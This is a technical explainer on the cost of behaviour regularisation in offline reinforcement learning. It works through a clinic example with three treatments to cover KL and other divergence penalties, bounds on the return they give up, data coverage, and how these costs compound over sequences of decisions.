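# The cost of behaviour regularisation in offline policy learning

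## What is behaviour regularisation, and what is meant by its cost?

Offline policy learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed log of past decisions, without being able to try new ones. It is also called offline or batch reinforcement learning. A hospital faces this problem when it wants better treatment rules but cannot experiment on its patients, as does a company that has years of recommendation logs but is reluctant to run live tests.

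Behaviour regularisation is a standard tool in offline policy learning. The learner picks the rule with the best estimated results after subtracting a penalty that grows as the rule departs from whatever produced the log. This guards against errors about actions that the log hardly covers, since a treatment tried once or twice can look excellent by luck. The cost is that if the people who made the log could have done better, a rule that stays close to what they did gives up some of the available improvement.

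### A clinic's log

Suppose a clinic has three treatments, A, B and C, for one common complaint. Each line of its log records a description of the patient (the context, or state), the treatment given (the action) and a number for the outcome (the reward), here 1 for recovery within a month and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing treatments, and π(a|s) is the probability that it gives treatment a to a patient in state s.

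The behaviour policy, π_b, is the rule that produced the log. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines it as the frequency of each action given each state in the data, so it exists even if ten doctors with different habits filled in the log and none of them knowingly followed it. The learner usually has to estimate π_b, most simply by fitting the policy that makes the logged actions as likely as possible.

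When each visit is independent of the others, the problem is a contextual bandit, and the return J(π) is the average reward when π chooses the treatments. Often, though, today's treatment changes the patient's condition at next month's visit. The problem is then a Markov decision process, which adds probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later rewards less weight. The return becomes the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, and the policy also influences which states come up. A policy's occupancy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, treat the contextual bandit as the special case γ = 0.

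For a single type of patient and a single visit, let the numbers be these:

| Treatment | Share of the log | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 20% | 0.60 |
| C | 0% | 0.70 |

The learner never sees the last column. It has estimates for A and B, and nothing at all for C.

### The penalty

A behaviour-regularised learner looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) − alpha · D(π‖π_b)

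where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two policies agree and positive when they differ, and alpha is the regularisation strength. At alpha = 0 the penalty vanishes. As alpha grows without limit, the best the learner can do is copy the log.

The general form comes from Wu and colleagues' framework, behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC). Several earlier methods already kept the learned policy close to the data, but each measured closeness differently and added its own extra components. Wu and colleagues wrote these methods as variants of BRAC so that they could swap the components and test them one at a time. One of the methods, BCQ, fits the framework only loosely because it has no penalty and instead restricts the policy to small adjustments of actions sampled from a model of the data.

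In a Markov decision process, the penalty can be applied in different places. BRAC's "value penalty" subtracts it from the reward at every step, so r_t becomes r_t − alpha · D(π(·|s_t)‖π_b(·|s_t)) and the estimated value of an action includes future penalties. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form for teams of agents. BRAC's other variant applies the penalty only when improving the policy, not when estimating values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) penalises the divergence between occupancies, so a policy is also penalised for steering patients into states that are rare in the log.

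Most of the divergences in this literature are f-divergences. Take the ratio x = π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), apply a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average the result over actions drawn from π_b. Different choices of f give quite different penalties, as three candidate policies for the clinic show:

| Divergence | f(x) | Half A, half B | Always B | 72% A, 18% B, 10% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_b) | x log x | 0.22 | 1.61 | infinite |
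| Forward KL, KL(π_b‖π) | −log x | 0.19 | infinite | 0.11 |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | 0.56 | 4.00 | infinite |

Reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio under the learned policy, and forward KL averages it under the behaviour policy. Forward KL is therefore infinite if the learned policy drops a treatment that the doctors used, but the penalty for adding one they never used is very small. Reverse KL and chi-squared are infinite if the learned policy adds a treatment the doctors never used, and stay finite if it only drops one they did use.

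This matters a good deal offline, because the learner may be unable to find the best policy from the log. With the true recovery rates and alpha = 0.1, the best policy under a forward KL penalty gives C to 40% of patients, but the learner could not discover this from any amount of logged data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, point out that for rewards between 0 and 1 this problem can arise whenever alpha is below 1. The remedy is to search only among policies that use logged actions.

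### Four policies

Discussions of the penalty's cost go wrong most easily by mixing up four policies. In the clinic, with a reverse KL penalty and alpha = 0.1, they are:

- The behaviour policy π_b gives A to 80% of patients and B to 20%. Its return is 0.52.
- The unregularised optimum π* always gives C, for a return of 0.70.
- The best policy the data cover always gives B, for a return of 0.60. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it the in-sample optimal policy: the best one that uses only actions with some probability under π_b.
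- The regularised optimum π*_alpha maximises true return minus the penalty, with no estimation error anywhere. Under reverse KL it weights each action in proportion to π_b(a|s) · exp(r/alpha), which here means B for 40% of patients and A for the rest. Its return is 0.54.

The regularisation cost is J(π*) − J(π*_alpha), the true return of the second policy minus that of the fourth. Here it is 0.16. Of that, 0.10 arises because the doctors never used C, and would remain however small the clinic made alpha. The other 0.06 comes from the pull towards A.

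The order of the four returns follows from how the penalty works. The behaviour policy incurs no penalty, so the penalised score of π*_alpha is at least J(π_b), and removing the penalty cannot lower that score. A reverse KL penalty also keeps π*_alpha on logged actions, so it cannot beat the best covered policy. In the clinic, the cost must therefore lie between 0.10 and 0.18 for every alpha above zero. A policy that improves on the doctors may still be poor, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a KL penalty can give bad results when the behaviour policy is far from optimal.

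The meaning of π* also varies between papers. Rashidinejad et al. and Zhan et al. use it for the policy with the highest unpenalised return. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji et al., 2025) uses it for the regularised optimum and measures success by the penalised score. A learner that matches this second π* exactly has zero error by that measure but still incurs the whole regularisation cost.

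Many methods penalise departure from a reference policy, which is a fifth policy when it differs from the one that produced the log. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that a KL penalty is behaviour regularisation only when the two policies are the same. If the clinic penalised departures from a published guideline that recommends C, the penalty would push the learner towards a treatment it has no data on.

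### Splitting the shortfall

A real learner has a finite log and ends up with some policy π̂. Its shortfall against the unregularised optimum splits exactly in two:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π*_alpha)] + [J(π*_alpha) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the regularisation cost and the second is the estimation error. Suppose B's few logged patients happened to do badly, so the learner estimates B's recovery rate at 0.40 when the true rate is 0.60. With alpha = 0.1, it gives B to 8% of patients, for a return of 0.508. The shortfall is 0.192, of which 0.160 is regularisation cost and 0.032 is estimation error. If the clinic keeps logging under the same habits, the estimates for A and B converge to the true rates and the estimation error goes to zero, but the regularisation cost stays at 0.160 because it doesn't depend on the size of the log.

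The estimation error can also be negative. If B's estimated recovery rate had, by luck, been 0.70, the learner would have given B to 65% of patients and reached a value of 0.565, which is better than the regularised optimum. This is because the penalty makes π*_alpha give B to too few patients, and overestimating B's recovery rate partly corrects that.

Zhan and colleagues use this split to prove that a regularised learner can compete with the unregularised optimum. Their bound on the first bracket takes two lines. Since π*_alpha has the highest penalised score, for any other policy π

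J(π*_alpha) − alpha · D(π*_alpha‖π_b) ≥ J(π) − alpha · D(π‖π_b)

and rearranging, with D never negative, gives J(π) − J(π*_alpha) ≤ alpha · D(π‖π_b). Against "always B" in the clinic this promises a gap of at most 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.161. The actual gap is 0.060, so the bound is safe but loose. Against "always C" the divergence is infinite and the bound is empty.

For the second bracket, Zhan and colleagues prove a bound that falls with the fourth root of the sample size and has the square root of alpha in its denominator. A smaller alpha therefore tightens the first bound but loosens the second once alpha is already small. The claim that estimation error vanishes with more data assumes that the learner's models can represent the right answer and that its optimiser finds it. When either assumption fails, Zhan and colleagues' bound includes an error term that remains however much data is added.

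### Coverage

How fast the estimation error shrinks depends on how well the log covers the target policy. The usual measure of coverage is single-policy concentrability, C, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the policy's occupancy to the pair's share of the data. In a contextual bandit, the mix of patients is the same under every policy, so Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the largest value of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s).

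In the clinic, the coefficient C is 1.25 for "always A", 5 for "always B" and infinite for "always C". If the doctors had given treatment C to one patient in a hundred, the coefficient for "always C" would be finite, at 100, but a log of a thousand patients would still hold only about ten relevant cases. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the target policy itself produced the log.

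All-policy concentrability is the largest such ratio over every policy the learner might consider. Requiring it to be finite is much stricter, since a single treatment missing from the log makes it infinite, as C does here. Rashidinejad and colleagues build their theory on the single-policy version for the optimal policy, which requires only that the log contain the actions that policy would take.

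The ratio also lets us define "the best policy the data cover" by degree of coverage. Zhan and colleagues let the practitioner cap the ratio and aim to do nearly as well as the best policy under that cap. A cap of 5 still allows the clinic to use "always B", but a cap of 3 limits B to 60% of patients, for a return of 0.56.

The regularised optimum is easier to cover than the policies that outperform it. At alpha = 0.1, its ratio in the clinic is about 2. Hao and colleagues observe that under a reverse KL penalty towards the behaviour policy, this ratio is always finite because π*_alpha uses exactly the actions that π_b uses. This guarantee doesn't hold when the reference policy is not the behaviour policy.

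### Other notations

Papers write the strength of the penalty in different ways, and in one well-known method, TD3+BC, a larger alpha means a weaker penalty. Fujimoto and Gu introduced TD3+BC in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It takes an existing online algorithm, TD3, and adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. Xiao and colleagues note that this amounts to a KL penalty if the policies are Gaussian with a fixed spread. TD3+BC divides the value term by the average size of the value estimates, then multiplies it by alpha, and leaves the squared distance unchanged. An alpha of 4 is closer to plain reinforcement learning, 1 is closer to imitation, and the default is 2.5. To convert alpha to a penalty strength, divide the whole objective by the weight on the value term. If the value estimates average 100 in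 size, the default corresponds to a strength of 100/2.5 = 40. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) restates the same method with alpha on the imitation term instead.

| Source | Symbol | Equivalent alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | alpha | alpha |
| Hao and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues (2025); Zhao and colleagues (2026) | eta | 1/eta |
| Xiao and colleagues | tau | tau |
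| Fujimoto and Gu | alpha, on the value term | average size of the value estimates, divided by their alpha |
| *Improving TD3-BC* | alpha, on the imitation term | alpha |

Alpha has a different meaning in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper, where it measures how sharply f curves. The function −log x gives forward KL under the definition above, but Wu and colleagues obtain reverse KL from it because they average under the learned policy and invert the ratio.

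Finally, papers scale the return differently, so their losses may not be directly comparable. Rashidinejad and colleagues sum discounted rewards without rescaling, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the return can reach 1/(1 − γ). Zhan and colleagues multiply this sum by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 on Zhan and colleagues' scale is a loss of 1 on the unscaled return. Their alpha must also be multiplied by 100 in the conversion, because their penalty is a single divergence between occupancies and does not grow with the horizon. When a penalty is applied at every step, alpha needs no such correction because the penalty scales with the rewards.

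## How much return does a KL penalty give up in a single decision?

For a single decision under a reverse KL penalty, the optimal regularised policy has an explicit formula. If the true rewards are known, we can use it to calculate exactly how much return the penalty gives up and how loose the simpler bounds are.

### The formula

Take one context and drop s from the notation. The penalised score of a policy π is

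Σ π(a) · r(a) − alpha · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π_b(a))

Since r(a) equals alpha · log exp(r(a)/alpha), the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_b(a). The products π_b(a) · exp(r(a)/alpha) do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, Z. This gives a proper policy,

π*_alpha(a) = π_b(a) · exp(r(a)/alpha) / Z

and the score of any policy π becomes

alpha · log Z − alpha · KL(π‖π*_alpha)

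The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π*_alpha and lowers the score otherwise, so π*_alpha is the only maximiser. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result in this form. The proof relies only on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, so it needs no calculus.

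The formula is much older than these papers. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

The formula multiplies the odds of one action against another in the logged data by exp(reward difference/alpha). In the clinic, the doctors chose B over A at odds of 1 to 4, and B's recovery rate is higher by 0.1. At alpha = 0.1 the factor is e, about 2.72, which raises the odds to 0.68 to 1 and B's share to 40%. With several types of patient, the formula applies to each type separately, as in the contextual bandits of Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the overall loss in return is the average over types.

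### Bounding the cost without the formula

The proof of Zhan and colleagues' bound drops the regularised optimum's own divergence from the log. Keeping that term gives a sharper bound, which like the original holds for any divergence:

J(π*) − J(π*_alpha) ≤ alpha · [KL(π*‖π_b) − KL(π*_alpha‖π_b)] ≤ alpha · KL(π*‖π_b)

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives both versions, and the sharper one is far more accurate when alpha is small.

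If there is a single best action a*, the unregularised optimal policy π* always takes it, so KL(π*‖π_b) equals log(1/π_b(a*)). The penalty therefore reduces return by at most alpha · log(1/π_b(a*)), called "the linear bound" below. If several actions tie for best, Müller and Cayci show that their combined share of the logged decisions replaces π_b(a*). For example, two treatments that tie for best and each make up 5% of the logged decisions give the same bound as a single best treatment with 10%.

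The regularised optimum never has a lower return than the behaviour policy. The score formula shows that the gain is exactly alpha times the sum of the two KL divergences between π*_alpha and π_b, one in each direction. For the clinic at alpha = 0.1, the gain is 0.1 × (0.109 + 0.095), or about 0.020, which raises the return from 0.520 to 0.540.

A learner with estimation error has no such guarantee. The clinic that underestimated B ended up at 0.508, below the doctors.

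### A good action in a tenth of the log

Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the behaviour policy takes the good one 10% of the time. The cost equals the probability that π*_alpha takes the bad action:

cost = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · exp(1/alpha))

| alpha | Share of the good action | Exact cost | Bound with both divergences | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.77 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
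| 0.5 | 45% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.23 |

Copying the logged behaviour loses 0.9 of return, and no regularised optimum can lose more. The linear bound falls below 0.9 only when alpha is under 0.39, so it is no help in the first two rows. In the last row it is more than 500 times the actual loss.

The linear bound is loose at small alpha because it drops the regularised optimum's divergence from the log. At alpha = 1 the regularised optimum has barely moved, and this divergence is only 0.07. At alpha = 0.1 it is 2.298, close to the maximum of log 10 = 2.303, which is the divergence of π*. The two divergences nearly cancel in the sharper bound, but the linear bound keeps only the larger one. The sharper bound still differs from the exact cost by alpha · KL(π*‖π*_alpha), which can be checked by comparing the scores of π*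 and π*_alpha in the score formula. This difference also goes to zero as the two policies converge.

The exact amount of return given up falls so fast as alpha shrinks because the odds of the good action grow exponentially in 1/alpha, whereas the linear bound shrinks only in proportion to alpha. When the penalty is strong, the return improves slowly. The return of π*_alpha rises with 1/alpha at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*_alpha. In this example, the variance starts at 0.09, peaks at 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely, and then falls towards zero. At alpha = 10, the gain over the behaviour policy is only about 0.009. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also notes that strong penalties hold the policy close to the reference and leave a large difference from the unpenalised objective.

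### The strength that loses half the gap

For two actions whose rewards differ by Delta, with the better one making up a share p of the log, the cost is

Delta · (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p · exp(Delta/alpha))

Half the gap is gone when π*_alpha takes each action half the time. This happens when exp(Delta/alpha) equals (1 − p)/p, so

alpha_half = Delta / log((1 − p)/p)

The formula needs p below one half, since otherwise even the behaviour policy gives up no more than half the gap. With Delta = 1 the values are:

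| Share of the log, p | alpha_half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 0.07 |

The size of the gap affects alpha_half more than the rarity of the good action does. Going from one in ten to one in a million reduces alpha_half by a factor of about six. But alpha_half is proportional to the gap, so if treatments differ by 0.1 instead of 1, every value in the table shrinks tenfold. For the clinic's choice between A and B, with p = 0.2 and Delta = 0.1, alpha_half is 0.072. The clinic's alpha of 0.1 is above that, so it loses 0.06 of the 0.10 that separates A from B.

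The same algebra gives the penalty strength, alpha, for any target. Dymetman applies it to language models that receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a penalty that ties the trained model to the original. To reach 90% correct answers, alpha should be 0.23 if the original model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, it needs no change and alpha can be infinite. Because the effect of a given alpha depends so much on the original model, Dymetman recommends choosing the target success rate first and deriving alpha from it. This requires an estimate of p. With rewards other than 0 and 1, it also requires the gap, which an offline learner has to estimate from the same log.

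Setting alpha from the linear bound makes the penalty far weaker than necessary. In the 10% example, to keep the lost return at 0.01, the exact formula gives alpha = 0.147, while the linear bound gives 0.0043, about 34 times smaller. A penalty that weak offers much less protection against errors in the estimated rewards.

### When the linear bound is close

The linear bound contains no gap. It has to hold for every set of rewards, including those for which a given alpha does the most damage. Keep p = 0.1 and alpha = 0.2, and vary the difference between the two rewards:

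| Gap | Exact cost | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.46 |
| 0.42 | 0.220 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 0.057 | 0.46 |

The penalty gives up the most return when the gap in value between the actions is about 2.1 times alpha, where the loss reaches almost half the linear bound. The loss is smaller on either side because a small gap leaves little return to lose and a large one outweighs the penalty. In a clinic with many types of patient, the same alpha could therefore lose nearly nothing where one treatment is clearly better, and lose the most where the advantage is moderate.

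The worst case moves closer to the linear bound as the good action becomes rarer in the log. If the good action makes up one in a million of the logged actions, the penalty gives up the most return when the gap is about 11.5 times alpha. It then gives up 10.5 times alpha, compared with a bound of 13.8 times alpha. The linear bound therefore can't be improved much without some knowledge of the gap.

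Such rare good actions arise naturally in problems with a great many actions. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, analyses one good option among d, where all the others are worse by the same Delta. He uses an entropy penalty, which has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a log that contains every action equally often. Weed shows that, for any fraction ε, the lost return stays above (1 − ε) · Delta when alpha is at least Delta/log(ε · d). With a million actions and a gap of 1, the regularised optimum at alpha = 0.087 takes the good action only 9% of the time, so it loses 0.91 in return, compared with a linear bound of 1.20. At alpha = 0.05 the loss falls to 0.002, while the bound is still 0.69.

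After the collapse starts, a bound that uses the gap is much better. Let Delta be the action gap, the difference between the best action and the next best, and let alpha be no larger than Delta. Each inferior action's share is then at most its logged share, divided by p and multiplied by exp(−its own gap/alpha). Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

cost ≤ Delta · ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−Delta/alpha)

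In the 10% example, this gives 0.061 at alpha = 0.2 and 0.0004 at alpha = 0.1, almost exactly the return actually given up. Weed proves an exponential bound of this kind for linear programs in general, with explicit constants. A 1994 result by Cominetti and San Martín had described only the limit. Müller and Cayci prove a counterpart for sequences of decisions.

The exponential bound has a weakness of its own, which is that one nearly optimal action makes Delta tiny. Suppose a log contains 101 treatments equally often, with recovery rates of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The action gap is 0.01, and over a wide range of strengths the cost is close to alpha itself:

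| alpha | Exact cost | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.23 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.046 |

Halving alpha from 0.1 roughly halves the lost return, in line with the linear bound, although the bound is about five times too high. The loss starts to fall exponentially only when alpha is well below the spacing of 0.01. There is always some treatment slightly worse than the best, and the penalty keeps the policy spread over the treatments within about alpha of the best. To handle this, Weed treats all options within a tolerance of the best as equally good. The exponential bound then uses the gap between that group and the rest, and the tolerance is added to the loss.

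### Actions missing from the log

If the log never contains the best action, π_b(a*) is zero. The formula multiplies π_b(a*) by exp(r(a*)/alpha), so the action's probability stays zero for every positive alpha.

The cost then has a floor equal to the reward of the best action minus the reward of the best logged action. Everything above the floor follows the earlier formulas, with the best logged action in the role of a*. In the clinic the floor is 0.10:

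| alpha | Share of B | Return | Regularisation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.540 | 0.160 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 0.565 | 0.135 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.597 | 0.103 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.600 | 0.100 |

As alpha falls to zero, the regularised optimum approaches the best logged action, "always B". At exactly alpha = 0, the optimum jumps to "always C", which is no use to a clinic with no data on C. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) therefore compares a learner with the best policy that has sufficient support in the data, rather than the best policy overall.

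When several logged actions tie for best, the limiting policy divides the probability among them in the same proportions as the log. This split does not affect the return, but it depends on the learner being able to represent any policy. Dymetman trained a small sequence model that could not represent the limiting policy on a task with nine correct sequences. At alpha = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on one of them.

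A very rare action differs in principle from a missing one. If the doctors gave C to one patient in a million, the exact regularised optimum would give it to half of all patients at alpha = 0.008, and to nearly all of them at alpha = 0.004. Language models give every possible answer some probability, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct answers are too improbable to turn up in a finite sample. In the same way, a log of 10,000 clinic visits would have only about a 1% chance of including any patient who received C. Without such a patient, the estimated π_b(C) is zero, and a learner that relies on this estimate faces the floor of 0.10 again.

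## How does the cost build up over a sequence of decisions?

In a Markov decision process, the one-step formula still gives the regularised optimum in each state if a longer-term value takes the place of the immediate reward. Let V_alpha(s) be the best penalised score obtainable from state s onwards, and let Q_alpha(s, a) be the reward for action a plus γ times the expected V_alpha of the next state. Under a reverse KL penalty,

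π*_alpha(a|s) = π_b(a|s) · exp((Q_alpha(s, a) − V_alpha(s))/alpha)

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this is the only optimal policy and that it is the same for every starting state.

Because V_alpha includes future penalties, it is never above the true optimal value. If good outcomes from a state require actions that are rare in the log, V_alpha underestimates the state's value, and the policy is less likely to choose actions that lead there. The cost of a long sequence can therefore be far more than the sum of its one-step costs.

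### Summing the linear bound

The proof of the linear bound carries over, with the KL divergence summed over the states that π* visits:

K = expected value under π* of Σ γ^t · KL(π*(·|s_t)‖π_b(·|s_t))

J(π*) − J(π*_alpha) ≤ alpha · K

Müller and Cayci give this bound with all returns multiplied by 1 − γ, while the figures here use the plain discounted sum. If π* takes a single best action in each state, K adds up log(1/π_b(a*|s)) along the path π* follows. How the doctors act in states that π* never reaches does not affect K.

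The exact cost carries over too. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, both use the fact that any policy's penalised score falls short of the best one by alpha times its summed KL divergence from π*_alpha. Applying this to π* gives

cost = alpha · [D(π*‖π_b) − D(π*_alpha‖π_b) − D(π*‖π*_alpha)]

where each D sums the KL divergence along the path of its first policy.

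When the logged data contain every action equally often, Liu bounds the cost by alpha · H · log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. To keep the cost below ε, alpha should be about ε/(H · log|A|). With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and a tolerated cost of 1 out of a possible 100, alpha is about 0.0043.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, bound the cost for any strongly convex penalty that stays between L and U in every state. A policy's true value minus its penalised value is then between L/(1 − γ) and U/(1 − γ). Applying this to both π* and the regularised optimum gives a cost of at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) from every starting state. For a divergence multiplied by alpha, L is zero and U is alpha times the largest possible divergence, so the bound is again proportional to alpha.

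This generality makes the bound looser. Suppose patients return every month, γ is 0.99, alpha is 0.1, and the doctors chose the best treatment 20% of the time in every state. The linear bound is 0.1 × 100 × 1.61, or about 16 out of a possible 100. If the doctors also gave a useless treatment to one patient in 10,000, Geist and colleagues' bound is 0.1 × 100 × 9.21, or about 92, even though π* never uses that treatment. If the doctors never gave it, U is infinite unless we remove the treatment from the problem.

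### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a task consists of ten decisions with two options each. The behaviour policy picks the right option half the time, and the reward is 1 if all ten decisions are right and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the optimal policy has a return of 1 and the behaviour policy has a return of 1/1024.

When actions have deterministic consequences, the regularised optimum produces each whole trajectory in proportion to its probability under π_b times exp(total reward/alpha), as Liu notes. Trajectories then behave like single actions. The successful one has a share of 1/1024 in the log and a reward 1 higher than all the others, so

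cost = 1023 / (1023 + exp(1/alpha))

The table compares this with a single decision worth 1 and with ten unrelated decisions worth 0.1 each. The behaviour policy is right half the time in every case.

| alpha | One decision worth 1 | Ten decisions, all must be right | Ten decisions worth 0.1 each | Linear bound for ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| 0.144 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
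| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

At alpha = 0.2, the penalty does almost no harm over one decision but severe harm over ten, mostly in the early decisions. If the first nine decisions are right, the regularised optimal policy makes the tenth correctly 99.3% of the time, because the full reward of 1 depends on it. It makes the first correctly only 56% of the time, because the reward is still nine more penalised decisions away and V_alpha retains little of its value.

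The trajectory shortcut fails when outcomes are random, because it favours lucky outcomes as well as good choices. For example, a log might contain two equally common choices, a sure reward of 0.6 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. At alpha = 0.1, weighting trajectories by exp(reward/alpha) would put 96% of the weight on the gamble. The regularised optimum depends on average rewards instead, and chooses the gamble only 27% of the time.

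The next table gives the alpha at which the penalty loses half the return, for longer tasks of the same all-or-nothing kind:

| Number of decisions | Log right 50% of the time at each decision | Log right 90% of the time at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.144 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.072 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.095 |

The tolerable alpha shrinks as the number of decisions grows, and for long tasks it is roughly inversely proportional to that number. With a competent behaviour policy, the problem appears only in longer tasks, but it still appears. A policy that is 90% accurate per decision completes a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

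When the same total reward is spread over unrelated decisions, a longer horizon instead shrinks the gap at each decision. With ten decisions, each is worth only 0.1, so alpha has to be small compared with 0.1. Reducing the cost to 0.04 takes an alpha of 0.031, compared with 0.1 for the all-or-nothing task. If each decision were worth 1, the return would grow with the horizon, and the same alpha would lose the same fraction of the return at any horizon.

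### The gradient flow and the exponential rate

Müller and Cayci explain why the loss in the ten-decision task collapses so suddenly. Let t = 1/alpha, so that t rises from zero as the penalty weakens. The regularised optimum then starts at π_b and changes according to

dπ(a|s)/dt = π(a|s) · A(s, a)

where A(s, a), the advantage, is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following it from the start. The advantages contain no penalty. The regularised optima for all values of alpha therefore lie on one path, a gradient flow that climbs the unregularised return. The penalty decides only how far along the path the policy stops.

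The rule comes from the logarithm of π*_alpha(a|s)/π_b(a|s), which equals t · Q_alpha − t · V_alpha. Each term is a maximum over policies of t times the return minus the summed divergence. As t increases, each maximum grows at a rate equal to the maximising policy's return, so the difference grows at a rate equal to the advantage. Müller and Cayci use a more general method. The summed divergence isn't convex in the policy, so they rewrite the problem as a linear program over occupancies, where the divergence is convex, and then map the flow back to policies.

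In the ten-decision task, the right choice at the first decision initially has only a tiny advantage, raising the chance of success by 1/512 compared with the wrong one. At the last decision, the difference is 1 if all the earlier choices were right. The flow therefore corrects the last decision first, which increases the advantage of the right choice at the ninth, and so on back to the first.

Once the policy is nearly optimal, the advantages are close to their final values. Let Delta be the smallest loss from taking one suboptimal action in any state and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of each suboptimal action then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Delta/alpha), apart from a slower-moving factor. For alpha of at most 1, Müller and Cayci's Theorem 4.2 gives

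cost ≤ (2 · r_max/(1 − γ)²) · alpha^(−K) · exp(−Delta · (1/alpha − 1))

where r_max is the largest reward in absolute size. K is the summed divergence from the linear bound, which controls how far the advantages still are from their final values. The proof uses that bound from every state, so K is safest read as its largest value over starting states. The theorem also gives a lower bound, with the same exponential and a positive power of alpha in front. The exponent Delta therefore cannot be improved.

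The theorem describes the eventual rate much better than it locates the collapse. In the ten-decision task, Delta is 1 and the exact cost at small alpha is about 1023 · exp(−1/alpha). K is 10 · log 2, or 6.93, so the factor alpha^(−K) is above 8 million at alpha = 0.1. Even without the constant in front, and with γ close to 1, the bound falls below 1 only when alpha is under about 0.044, where the true cost is already negligible. Delta is the same for ten decisions as for one, so a practitioner cannot use it alone to determine which alpha is safe.

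Theorem 4.2 requires the reference policy, here π_b, to give every action a positive probability in every state. It also requires every state to be reachable under every policy with this property. If some actions are missing from the log, we can delete them and apply the theorem to what remains, but the cost then has a floor, as it does for a single decision. In a long task this floor can be the entire return. In the ten-decision task, for example, it is 1 if the right option is missing at any step.

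When actions are continuous, the regularised optimum can earn nothing at any positive alpha. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of a single decision, choosing a number between 0 and 1, where only exactly 1/2 earns a reward. A uniform reference policy has positive density everywhere but picks 1/2 with probability zero, so the regularised optimum does too. This does not happen if value changes smoothly with the action.

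### Which optimal policy the penalty selects

Müller and Cayci, and separately Jhaveri and colleagues, prove that when several policies are optimal, the regularised optimum converges to the one with the smallest summed KL divergence from π_b. In a single decision between tied actions, that policy keeps the log's proportions, but over a sequence of decisions it can depart from them.

Suppose doctors gave each of two initial treatments, A and B, to half the patients. After A, either of two follow-ups leads to a full recovery, but after B only one does, and the doctors chose it half the time. The limiting policy gives A to two thirds of patients because two of the three successful combinations begin with A. Both initial treatments can achieve the same return, but B requires a further departure from the log at the follow-up.

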